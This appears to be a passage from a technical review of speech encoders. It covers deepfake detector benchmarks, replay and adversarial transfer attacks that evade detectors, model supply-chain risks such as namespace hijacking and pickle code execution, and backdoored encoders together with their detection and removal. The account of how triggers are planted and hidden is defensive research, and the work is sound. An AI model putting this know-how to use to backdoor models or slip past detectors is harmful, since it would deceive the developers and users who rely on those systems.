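d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to deviations in directions where real recordings vary little. Combining the distances from four layers gave an EER of 8.5% on the ASVspoof 2019 test, close to the 7.9% of a detector that used the same encoder but also trained on fakes. On the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, which has other generators and lossy compression, the EER was 22.1% for the distance method and 14.9% for the trained detector, so labelled fakes helped much more when conditions changed.

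In the same work, the elaborate classifier that had an EER of 14.9% with WavLM's features had an EER of 15.7% with hand-made features, so using WavLM lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points.

### Twenty encoders under the same conditions

*A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Adupa et al., March 2026) compared 20 frozen encoders. As in SUPERB, each detector learned a weighted sum of the encoder's layers and a small classifier. All the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and evaluated on eight test sets. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for some of the encoders, including XLS-R, the multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

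| Features | ASVspoof 2019 | The same with babble and reverberation | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake part | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbanks | 42.8% | 47.7% | 44.8% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.7% | 30.4% | 11.6% | 40.5% | 55.8% | 28.6% |
| data2vec | 7.7% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 29.2% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| HuBERT Large | 2.8% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 53.0% | 22.7% |
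| WavLM Large | 2.3% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 2.0% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 16.8% | 49.8% | 19.5% |
| XLS-R | 2.0% | 9.4% | 4.3% | 20.1% | 45.4% | 17.4% |

(data2vec's 7.7% is probably a misprint for 8.7%, the value that fits its mean.)

The filterbank row makes hand-made features look worse than they are. The detector did little better than guessing even on the collection that supplied its training data, so the small classifier evidently couldn't use them. On the 2021 deepfake set, a fairer baseline is the 15.7% that Niekurzak and colleagues report for hand-made features with a strong classifier. WavLM Large beats that by about four points and XLS-R by eleven, both with a much simpler classifier. The encoders' advantage therefore depends a lot on which one a developer picks.

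Ali and colleagues credit XLS-R's lead to its pretraining on more than 400,000 hours of speech in many languages. The comparison with wav2vec 2.0 Large supports this, because that model has nearly the same architecture and training task but was pretrained on English audiobooks, and its mean EER is 11 points higher. ASVspoof 5, one of the eight test sets, takes its recordings from a collection also used to pretrain XLS-R, but XLS-R leads on several other test sets too. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point are inconclusive.

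Noise and echo raised the equal error rate (EER) of every encoder in the table. WavLM was pretrained on speech with other voices mixed in, but this gave it little visible protection, since its EER rose about as much as HuBERT Large's. The results do not fully support Ali and colleagues' conclusion that encoders trained to predict or pick out a target stay resilient while those trained to reconstruct the sound degrade sharply. wav2vec 2.0, which belongs to their resilient group, went from 7.7% to 30.4%, a larger rise than that of DeCoAR 2.0, which learned by reconstruction and went from 7.6% to 22.1%.

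For compressed audio, they report averages of 13.5% for XLS-R and 18.1% for WavLM Large across the codecs in ASVspoof 5, close to the same encoders' results on the whole test set (14.4% and 17.5%). They give no figure for uncompressed audio, so these results don't show how much compression affects detection.

On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, all 20 encoders had EERs between 40% and 57%, too high for any practical use. The classifiers were trained only on fakes from 2019 or earlier, so they may well have failed to learn to use information that the encoders carry. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing detectors, similarly reports that a wav2vec-based detector was more than 90% accurate on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof sets but hardly better than chance on SpoofCeleb, which contains speech recorded outside the studio.

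### Which cues detectors use

In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (October 2026), Ge, Wang and Yamagishi looked for the part of the spectrum that detectors depend on. They used recordings in which the speech and the background sound could each be real or fake. They trained one detector on XLS-R, one on Whisper's encoder, and two on Qwen2-Audio, which also has a Whisper encoder. Then they muted one frequency band at a time. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) for fake speech over a real background.

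| Detector | Nothing muted | 0–0.8 kHz muted | 7.2–8 kHz muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 21.2% | 32.5% | 22.4% |
| Whisper encoder | 23.2% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio with a classifier | 23.7% | 25.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio answering in text | 23.3% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

XLS-R depends most on the lowest frequency band, which contains the pitch of the voice, and the Whisper detector depends most on the highest. Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder, rather than the classifier, determines which frequencies a detector relies on. Their Qwen2-Audio results complicate this conclusion, because removing the top band slightly improved those detectors but made the Whisper detector worse, even though both use the same kind of encoder.

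In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same encoder, WavLM Base+, with three different classifiers (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS) and identified the moments in 100 recordings that most influenced each verdict. AASIST relied mostly on pauses and background noise. CA-MHFA relied on individual speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants, and SLS relied on word boundaries and gaps in the spectrum.

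One test replaced the features of pauses with features typical of pauses in real speech. With the threshold fixed beforehand, the share of fakes that AASIST accepted rose from 4% to 99.99%. After the same change, SLS accepted 47% and CA-MHFA 5.5%. AASIST's equal error rate (EER) rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, because the scores of real and fake recordings shifted together. A new threshold could still separate them, but a deployed product wouldn't have that threshold.

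*Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (Mallat, Panariello et al., 2026) suggests that WavLM-based detectors also use jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Speech generators tend to get these wrong. In a frozen WavLM Base, the features followed both measures more closely in the higher layers, where detection was also best (an EER of 6.1% at layer 11). But those layers also encode word information strongly, so the match doesn't prove that detectors use jitter or shimmer.

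### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played real and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The recordings covered six languages and four speech generators.

Replay raised the equal error rate (EER) of all six public detectors tested. The EER of the best, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. RawNet2, which learns from the waveform without a pretrained encoder, went from 25.9% to 43.1%, and a Whisper-based detector went from 44.7% to 49.5%. The weakness therefore also affects detectors that don't use self-supervised encoders, and the wav2vec 2.0 detector was still the most accurate of the six after replay.

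Müller and colleagues then retrained that detector on five collections in turn. The best version had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. To harden it, they processed the training speech with room impulse responses, measurements of how a room and its equipment alter a sound. The table shows the percentage of recordings the detector classified correctly before and after hardening, rounded to the nearest whole number.

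| Source of the speech | Re-recorded, before → after | Original files, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 98% → 99% | 98% → 100% |
| XTTS v2 | 59% → 74% | 100% → 100% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 66% → 76% | 100% → 100% |
| VITS | 53% → 66% | 82% → 76% |
| Bark | 41% → 57% | 83% → 83% |

Almost all the damage is to the detection of fakes, which is what an attacker would want. Hardening lowered the EER on re-recorded speech from 18.2% to about 11%. The 11% figure may be optimistic, because the room measurements came from the same set-ups as the test recordings, and a real attacker would be in a different room.

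When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files at 15 to 40 dB, accuracy changed by no more than about three points for any generator, so noise doesn't explain the effect. They think playback removes subtle traces that the detector relies on. The outcome also depends on the training data. In some older collections, the fakes have poorer sound than the real speech. A detector trained on one of these can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake, and then it flags re-recorded real speech as well.

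### Whether detectors fail on the same recordings

If two detectors each misclassify 4% of recordings and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.16%. If they fail on the same recordings, both will be wrong on 4%, and the second detector doesn't help.

The three WavLM Base+ detectors that Staněk and colleagues built had EERs of 4.0%, 4.1% and 5.3%. If the detectors' errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.6% of the time. The combination the researchers trained on the three scores had an EER of 3.8%, barely better than the best single detector. The detectors' errors must therefore overlap heavily, even though the detectors rely on different cues.

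Staněk and colleagues chose 20 recordings that all three detectors had confidently misclassified. Most of the errors involved heavy compression, which the detectors mistook for a trace of synthesis. Most of the missed fakes came from one generator, a pretrained version of YourTTS. Because the sample includes only shared errors, it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

The YourTTS failure may come from WavLM itself. Mallat and colleagues tested the same fakes with a linear classifier on each layer of WavLM Base. The EER was above 30% in the later layers but lower in the middle ones. A detector that relies on the later layers could miss these fakes regardless of its classifier. WavLM Base and Base+ were trained separately, so this would be a weakness of the method rather than of one set of weights.

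Detectors built on different encoders can also fail together. All four detectors that Ge and colleagues trained did badly on speech from SoulX-Podcast, evidently because their training data included nothing from that generator. On SoulX-Podcast speech with a real background, the XLS-R detector had an EER of 36.7% and the Whisper detector 41.4%, compared with 3 to 5% for both on fakes from sources they had trained on.

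Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured how closely encoders agree by freezing six of them, training a linear classifier on each, and correlating the classifiers' scores on the hardest fakes. The correlation was 0.97 between XLS-R and HuBERT, but only 0.81 between WavLM and XLS-R and 0.80 between WavLM and HuBERT. One would expect HuBERT to agree more with WavLM than with XLS-R, because HuBERT Large and WavLM Large learned from labels made with the same network. The lowest correlation, 0.52, was between WavLM and ECAPA-TDNN, an encoder trained with labels to recognise speakers.

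These are correlations between the detectors' scores, not their errors. Two nearly perfect detectors both give fakes high scores and real speech low ones, so their scores will correlate strongly even if their few mistakes never coincide. The WavLM and XLS-R detectors disagreed on only 148 of 10,080 competition recordings. The organisers hadn't published the correct answers, so Kim and colleagues couldn't count how often both detectors were wrong.

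A proper test of whether a shared encoder leads detectors to make the same errors would combine the same classifier with several encoders, and several classifiers with the same encoder. It would train all of these detectors on the same recordings and count the errors they share at fixed thresholds. No one seems to have published such a test.

### What combining encoders gains

Kim and colleagues argue that using several encoders favours the defender, because one encoder is enough to catch a fake while the attacker has to get past all of them. But their own detector takes a weighted average of four scores, so three encoders that miss a fake can outweigh the one that catches it. A system that flagged a recording whenever any encoder did would fit the argument, but it would raise more false alarms. If four independent detectors each flagged 5% of real recordings, the combined system would flag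 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of them.

The measured gains from combining encoders are also hard to attribute to their variety. On the hardest fakes, after real speech from 40 more people was added to the training data, WavLM alone had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.962, and WavLM with XLS-R had 0.982. Adding two speaker-recognition encoders, ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, raised this to 0.999. But x-vector alone scored 0.998, so most of the improvement could come from adding one better detector.

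In the competition, the four-encoder system caught every fake made by other teams but flagged 11% of one set of real recordings. Part of that result came from a rule that labelled every file with an unusual sampling rate as fake, regardless of the encoders' scores.

Still, encoders are worth comparing before a developer chooses one. Combei, Stan and colleagues (2024), in *WavLM model ensemble for audio deepfake detection*, tried ten kinds of pretrained features for the ASVspoof 5 challenge and found the wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM families best. Their final combination of four models had EERs of 6.6% and 17.1% on the challenge's two evaluation sets.

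### Attacks that carry over from one detector to another

An attacker who can't inspect a detector may still be able to fool it with a fake prepared against a different one. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, cite earlier experiments in which adversarial perturbations transferred between audio deepfake detectors. They also point out that cleaning the input, the usual defense, can remove the traces that give a fake away. Their system therefore cleans a recording thoroughly only if a light cleaning shifts the detector's score a lot.

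The best evidence on what makes such attacks transfer isn't specific to speech. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) compared 60 detectors built on six networks. Transfer depended most on sharing the target's network under one attack method, and on sharing its pretraining and training data under another. An idealised attacker with many source detectors and both methods still succeeded 64% of the time on average when none of the sources matched the target's network or training data. If speech detectors behave similarly, choosing an unusual encoder would help but wouldn't be enough to prevent these attacks.

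Some fakes that fool one detector also fool others, even without added perturbation. *FoeGlass* (2026) searches for synthetic speech that one detector misses. In almost all cases, the speech it found also fooled other detectors more often than ordinary output from the same generator did. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 were relatively resistant to fakes from VITS, a generator represented in that dataset.

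Changing which layers a detector uses doesn't seem to help against fakes that have been filtered to evade detection. ASVspoof 5 includes several kinds of these fakes, and Mallat and colleagues found equal error rates above 20% for them at every layer of WavLM Base.

Ordinary progress in speech generation could also weaken detectors built on a particular encoder. StyleTTS 2, a speech generator from 2023, was trained to produce speech that a second network, using WavLM's features, would classify as real. The aim was natural-sounding speech, but this training also rewards the generator for removing the differences between real and generated speech that a WavLM-based detector could use.

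No published test seems to show whether StyleTTS 2 is harder for WavLM-based detectors to catch. The nearest result is in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026). Training a generator against two detectors raised the EER of a third from 0.9% to 23.3%, but none of the three used a self-supervised encoder. Researchers could test StyleTTS 2 directly by training its generator with and without the WavLM step and comparing how often detectors built on WavLM and on XLS-R catch each version.

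## How to check a downloaded speech encoder

All the systems described so far, from speech recognisers to deepfake detectors, start with a downloaded file. WavLM Large usually comes from the Hugging Face repository "microsoft/wavlm-large". SpeechBrain downloads the model automatically when a developer enters that name. The loading instructions on Hugging Face also use the name without a version, so code written this way gets whatever the repository contains at the time.

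A model's weights file can change while its name stays the same. According to the repository's history on Hugging Face, the account "patrickvonplaten" had uploaded the weights by 13 December 2021. A later file list there shows that on 16 December a commit (a recorded change) labelled only "correct" replaced the weights file with another of the same name. This was probably an honest correction, but developers who downloaded the model before and after the change got different files without warning.

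To avoid this, a developer can specify a commit's full identifier when loading the model. Or they can download the model once and load it from a local folder, which SpeechBrain also allows.

### When a name changes hands

A Hugging Face name consists of an author and a model. If the author deletes their account, someone else can register the same account name and recreate the model's address, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains. Programs that load the model by name will then download the new account holder's file. The technique comes from *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team demonstrated it against Google and Microsoft products, and names of transferred models are also at risk, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google,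 Microsoft Products*. Unit 42 concludes that a name alone is not enough reason to trust a model.

Microsoft is unlikely to delete its account, so the danger is greater for the many fine-tuned encoders that individuals publish. Specifying a commit helps here too, because a commit's identifier depends on the repository's contents. An impostor's repository won't contain the specified commit, so loading will fail.

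### What a hash or a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. The SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Hugging Face's page *wavlm-base / pytorch_model.bin* lists a hash beginning "b41ab60f" for WavLM Base. If a developer's copy produces the same hash, the copy matches the listed file byte for byte.

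A hash published beside the file doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the repository, because the attacker can replace both. A hash that the developer recorded earlier, or got from a separate source, would expose the change. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue is a poor second source for WavLM Base, because Microsoft marks its copy as coming from Hugging Face. Microsoft's GitHub repository, where Yun and colleagues got their WavLM weights, is better. GitHub and Hugging Face may package the weights differently, in which case the hashes won't match and the developer will have to load both files and compare the weights themselves.

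File size is a cruder check. WavLM Large has about 317 million weights, which take up 1.27 GB at four bytes each, close to the 1.26 GB that Hugging Face lists. Another account has a repository also called "wavlm-large", but Hugging Face lists its file at 880,502,012 bytes, which doesn't match the full model at either four or two bytes per weight. The file can't be a plain copy, though nothing suggests that it is malicious.

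A digital signature also identifies the signer. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who controls only the download page can't forge it, but the developer still has to know that the public key belongs to Microsoft. Hugging Face puts a "verified" badge on commits with a valid signature. The unrelated "wavlm-large" has one and Microsoft's 2021 upload doesn't, so a developer can't use the badge to tell whether a file is the official model.

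A developer who compared hashes with the original WavLM would detect the altered version that Yun and colleagues made. This check can't detect a backdoor that the original publisher planted, or the weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit in an encoder that no one has tampered with.

### Files that run code when they load

Loading a downloaded checkpoint can run an attacker's code on the developer's computer before anyone uses the encoder. The listed weights for WavLM Large are in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call any function that Python can import.

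Hugging Face scans pickle files and lists the functions they import. For WavLM Large, it found three, which rebuild arrays, store 32-bit numbers and create an ordered dictionary. A file of named weights needs little else, so a function for running system commands would be a clear warning.

PyTorch, which developers use to load these files, has a restricted mode called "weights_only" that is supposed to accept only harmless instructions. But a malicious file could run commands on the victim's machine even in this mode, according to *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. The person who found the flaw wrote in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. It was fixed in version 2.6.0.

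OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw in the same mode, with a severity of 8.8. A malicious file could write dictionary entries into an object that isn't a dictionary, or declare an array whose size doesn't match its data. Either could corrupt memory and might let the attacker run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, so a developer who had upgraded to 2.6.0 because of the earlier flaw was still exposed.

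The safetensors format avoids both flaws because it doesn't use pickle. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions to run. An automated account called SFconvertbot has proposed a safetensors version of WavLM Large at least twice, and Hugging Face lists one of these on a separate branch. A proposal changes the main version only if the owner accepts it, so a developer should check which file their program loads. If only the pickle file is available, they can open it on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and use that copy.

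Converting the file protects the computer but wouldn't remove a backdoor like the one Yun and colleagues planted. That backdoor is in the model's weights, and a virus scan wouldn't detect it either.

### Comparing an encoder with the original

If someone claims to have republished WavLM unchanged, the developer can load the original and compare every weight. If all the weights match and the software is the same, the two encoders will behave identically, so the developer doesn't need to run a benchmark. Small differences may come from rounding. Storing a weight in 16 bits (half precision) instead of 32 normally changes it by at most about 0.05%, so larger changes mean someone trained or edited the model. If there is no good explanation for the changes, the developer should use the original.

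Checking is harder when the publisher had a legitimate reason to change the weights, such as adapting WavLM to emotional speech. The developer then has to judge the encoder by its behaviour. Ordinary benchmarks may not help much, since the only clear sign of the siren backdoor in HuBERT was a fall in speaker identification accuracy from 81.9% to 76.9%.

### Whether a five-point fall means anything

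Suppose a developer sees the same fall with a checkpoint from an unfamiliar publisher. Some of it could come from the choice of test recordings. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of recordings, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Test recordings | Standard error | Five-point fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 points | 1.5 |
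| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 2.8 |
| 8,000 | 0.6 points | 7.8 |

A difference of two standard errors or more arises by chance about 5% of the time. A five-point fall therefore stands out from sampling error once the test has about 500 recordings. (Yun and colleagues don't report how many they used.)

The developer can measure the difference more precisely by testing both systems on the same recordings and looking only at those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the original alone is right on 90 of 1,000 recordings and the new encoder alone on 40. The difference is still five points, but its standard error is 1.1 points instead of 1.8. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because results on recordings of the same speaker tend to be similar.

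Retraining also adds variation that a larger test can't remove. The developer has to train a new classifier on each encoder, and the result depends partly on the classifier's random starting weights. Yun and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their untouched HuBERT scored within half a point of the separately pretrained one that Yang and colleagues tested, which suggests the variation is small, but two results aren't enough to establish that.

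The backdoored encoders varied more. When Yun and colleagues planted the siren backdoor at 10, 15 and 20 dB, speaker identification accuracy on clean speech was 76.9%, 78.6% and 74.5%, a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If ordinary retraining varied by that much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and a five-point fall wouldn't be convincing. Training five classifiers on each encoder and comparing the averages would reduce this to 1.3 points, but only if the variation comes from training the classifier. To average out variation from training the encoder itself, the developer would need several encoders.

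So the developer could probably tell a five-point fall from chance, but this wouldn't establish its cause. One result suggests that the backdoor caused the fall in HuBERT, rather than the extra training. When Yun and colleagues aimed the backdoor at the convolutional layers, it failed, and speaker identification accuracy stayed at 81.7% despite the extra training. The developer has no such comparison for an unfamiliar checkpoint, and an encoder adapted to transcription might also lose speaker information without having a backdoor.

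### Playing sounds to the encoder

A more direct test checks whether adding a sound makes the features of different recordings nearly identical, as the siren did. A developer can add a siren to 50 varied recordings, compute the cosine similarity of all 1,225 pairs at each layer, and do the same with the original encoder. If the similarity rises almost to 1 only in the suspect encoder, something is wrong with it. The test needs no labels or downstream model. It should include the middle layers, because Yun and colleagues planted their backdoor in the fourth Transformer layer.

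But the developer has to guess the trigger. To find the backdoor that needs a beep followed by a bark, they would have to test sounds in ordered pairs, and a library of 100 sounds has 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs. Testing each pair on 50 ten-second recordings would take 1,375 hours of audio. This is feasible with a GPU, but an attacker can use three sounds, or a bark that isn't in the library.

### Searching for a trigger automatically

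*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called DECREE, which relies on the same effect but searches for the trigger instead of guessing it. In one backdoored image encoder, adding the trigger to random images raised the average similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.29 when the same trigger was used on a clean encoder.

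DECREE starts with a random pattern t and a mask m that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t

DECREE then adjusts both to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity between altered images above 0.99. (The published formula swaps m and 1 − m, which would favor the largest trigger instead of the smallest.) A small patch should be enough for a backdoored encoder, because the attacker trained it to respond to one. A clean encoder should need a much larger change. DECREE flags the encoder if the mask's total size is less than a tenth of the largest possible input's, by the same measure.

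Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 clean ones. Its search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders and still worked with images from outside the encoder's training data.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder so that its outputs for triggered images are less alike. In one test, this avoided detection but lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE may also miss triggers that spread across the whole image, as well as some stealthier attacks.

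### Whether the search would work on speech

Yun and colleagues consider DECREE and a similar tool, SSL-Cleanse, unsuitable for detecting their backdoor and report no test of either. They argue that both tools assume a backdoor aimed at a specific class, while theirs forces an intermediate layer's output towards a fixed vector. This objection seems too strong for DECREE. It was tested on backdoors with targets, but its search doesn't use a target or a class. The search looks for an input pattern that makes the features of different inputs alike, which is what the siren does.

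They also point out that an image trigger often replaces a patch of pixels, while a siren mixes with the speech. A speech version would need to search for an added waveform δ:

minimise ‖δ‖², while the average of cos(z(xᵢ + δ), z(xⱼ + δ)) stays above 0.99

Here z is the output of one encoder layer. The search would place δ at random points in the recordings so that its effect didn't depend on timing. A backdoored encoder should need a quieter δ than a clean one.

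The gap may be too small to use. A clean encoder also responds strongly to carefully designed sounds. Ziv and colleagues found single waveforms that could make almost any recording resemble a chosen sentence to a Whisper encoder. The search might find a similar weakness in a clean HuBERT and wrongly flag the model. A siren lasting a second or more is also closer to the spread-out image triggers that DECREE may miss than to a small white square.

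To set a threshold, researchers would have to run the search on many clean encoders of the same design, as Feng and colleagues did for image encoders. Few independently pretrained HuBERTs exist, and pretraining more is expensive. No one seems to have published a test of DECREE on a speech encoder. Yun and colleagues have released their code and models, so their HuBERT and WavLM would be a good place to start.

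### Training a clean replacement

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method that can be used on any suspect encoder without first detecting a backdoor. It trains a new encoder, starting from random weights, to imitate the suspect one on clean data. The trigger doesn't appear in that data, so the new encoder should learn the useful behaviour without the backdoor.

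Imitating the teacher's final features wasn't enough. In one experiment, the backdoor still worked 69% of the time after the new encoder had trained on those features and an ordinary pretraining loss. Han and colleagues therefore also made the new encoder match which parts of each image the teacher's layers respond to. They gave more weight to layers with high mutual information with the final features. The mutual information of X and Z is

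I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is what remains once Z is known.

Their estimates rose towards the last layer on clean images, and they concluded that most of the useful knowledge is there. But the output of any earlier layer completely determines the final features, so in principle every layer contains all the information about them. The estimates more likely show how easily another network can extract that information. The weights may still be useful in practice.

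MIMIC lowered the average success rate of BadEncoder, the image attack by Jia and colleagues, from 97.7% to 8.1%. Average accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 76.3% to 76.8%. Han and colleagues also tried using the triggers DECREE found to remove the backdoor, but the attack still worked 78.1% of the time, which suggests that triggers good enough to detect a backdoor may not be good enough to remove it.

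All of these experiments used images and a relatively small network, ResNet-18. MIMIC needed clean data equal to 4% of the pretraining set, which would be about 38 hours of speech for HuBERT Base and about 3,760 hours for WavLM Large. The copies that Hsu, Li and colleagues extracted from speech encoders were worse than the originals. No one has tested whether such a copy would inherit a siren backdoor, and the 69% result for images is a reason to check.

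### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better scanner can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The proofs concern classifiers trained on labelled data.

An attacker can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a check that treats part of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so they can't find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This assumes that the signature method is secure and that the tester can only send inputs and see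 outputs. Someone who inspected the network might find the check.

Another construction is also hard to detect by inspection, but it applies to much simpler models. These models use random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input using randomly chosen waves and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The attacker trains the model in the normal way on the normal data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way. Even someone with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell that these numbers aren't random, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random units, based on a different hard problem.

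Neither result proves that someone can hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a deep self-supervised network like HuBERT. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods an open question. To deliver a signature in audio, an attacker would also have to control small details of the input exactly. That is possible with an uploaded file, but if the audio is played aloud, echoes and the microphone would normally destroy the signature.

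The result rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. The signature backdoor can also survive further training, so a developer can't rely on training to remove it. Adding random noise to the input can disable a backdoor if the developer knows how much the attacker can change the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the developer will add can design a backdoor that withstands it.

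Goldwasser and colleagues also consider making the trainer prove that they followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also suits a company that rents computing power to run a known training method better than a developer who downloads an encoder someone else designed.

### What EU law requires

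Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including some speech systems, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. An encoder like WavLM is a pretrained component, and the duty falls on the company that provides the finished system.

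Whether a speech system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recognising emotions and remotely identifying people from biometric data, which can include their voices. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The biometric category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a voice login for a bank account. Transcription isn't on the list by itself, but it could be covered as part of a system that assesses job applicants. A deepfake detector could be covered if police use it to judge the reliability of evidence.

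An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for pretrained encoders, but the Act does require providers to document their use of third-party pretrained systems. It would be sensible to record the repository name, commit and hash.
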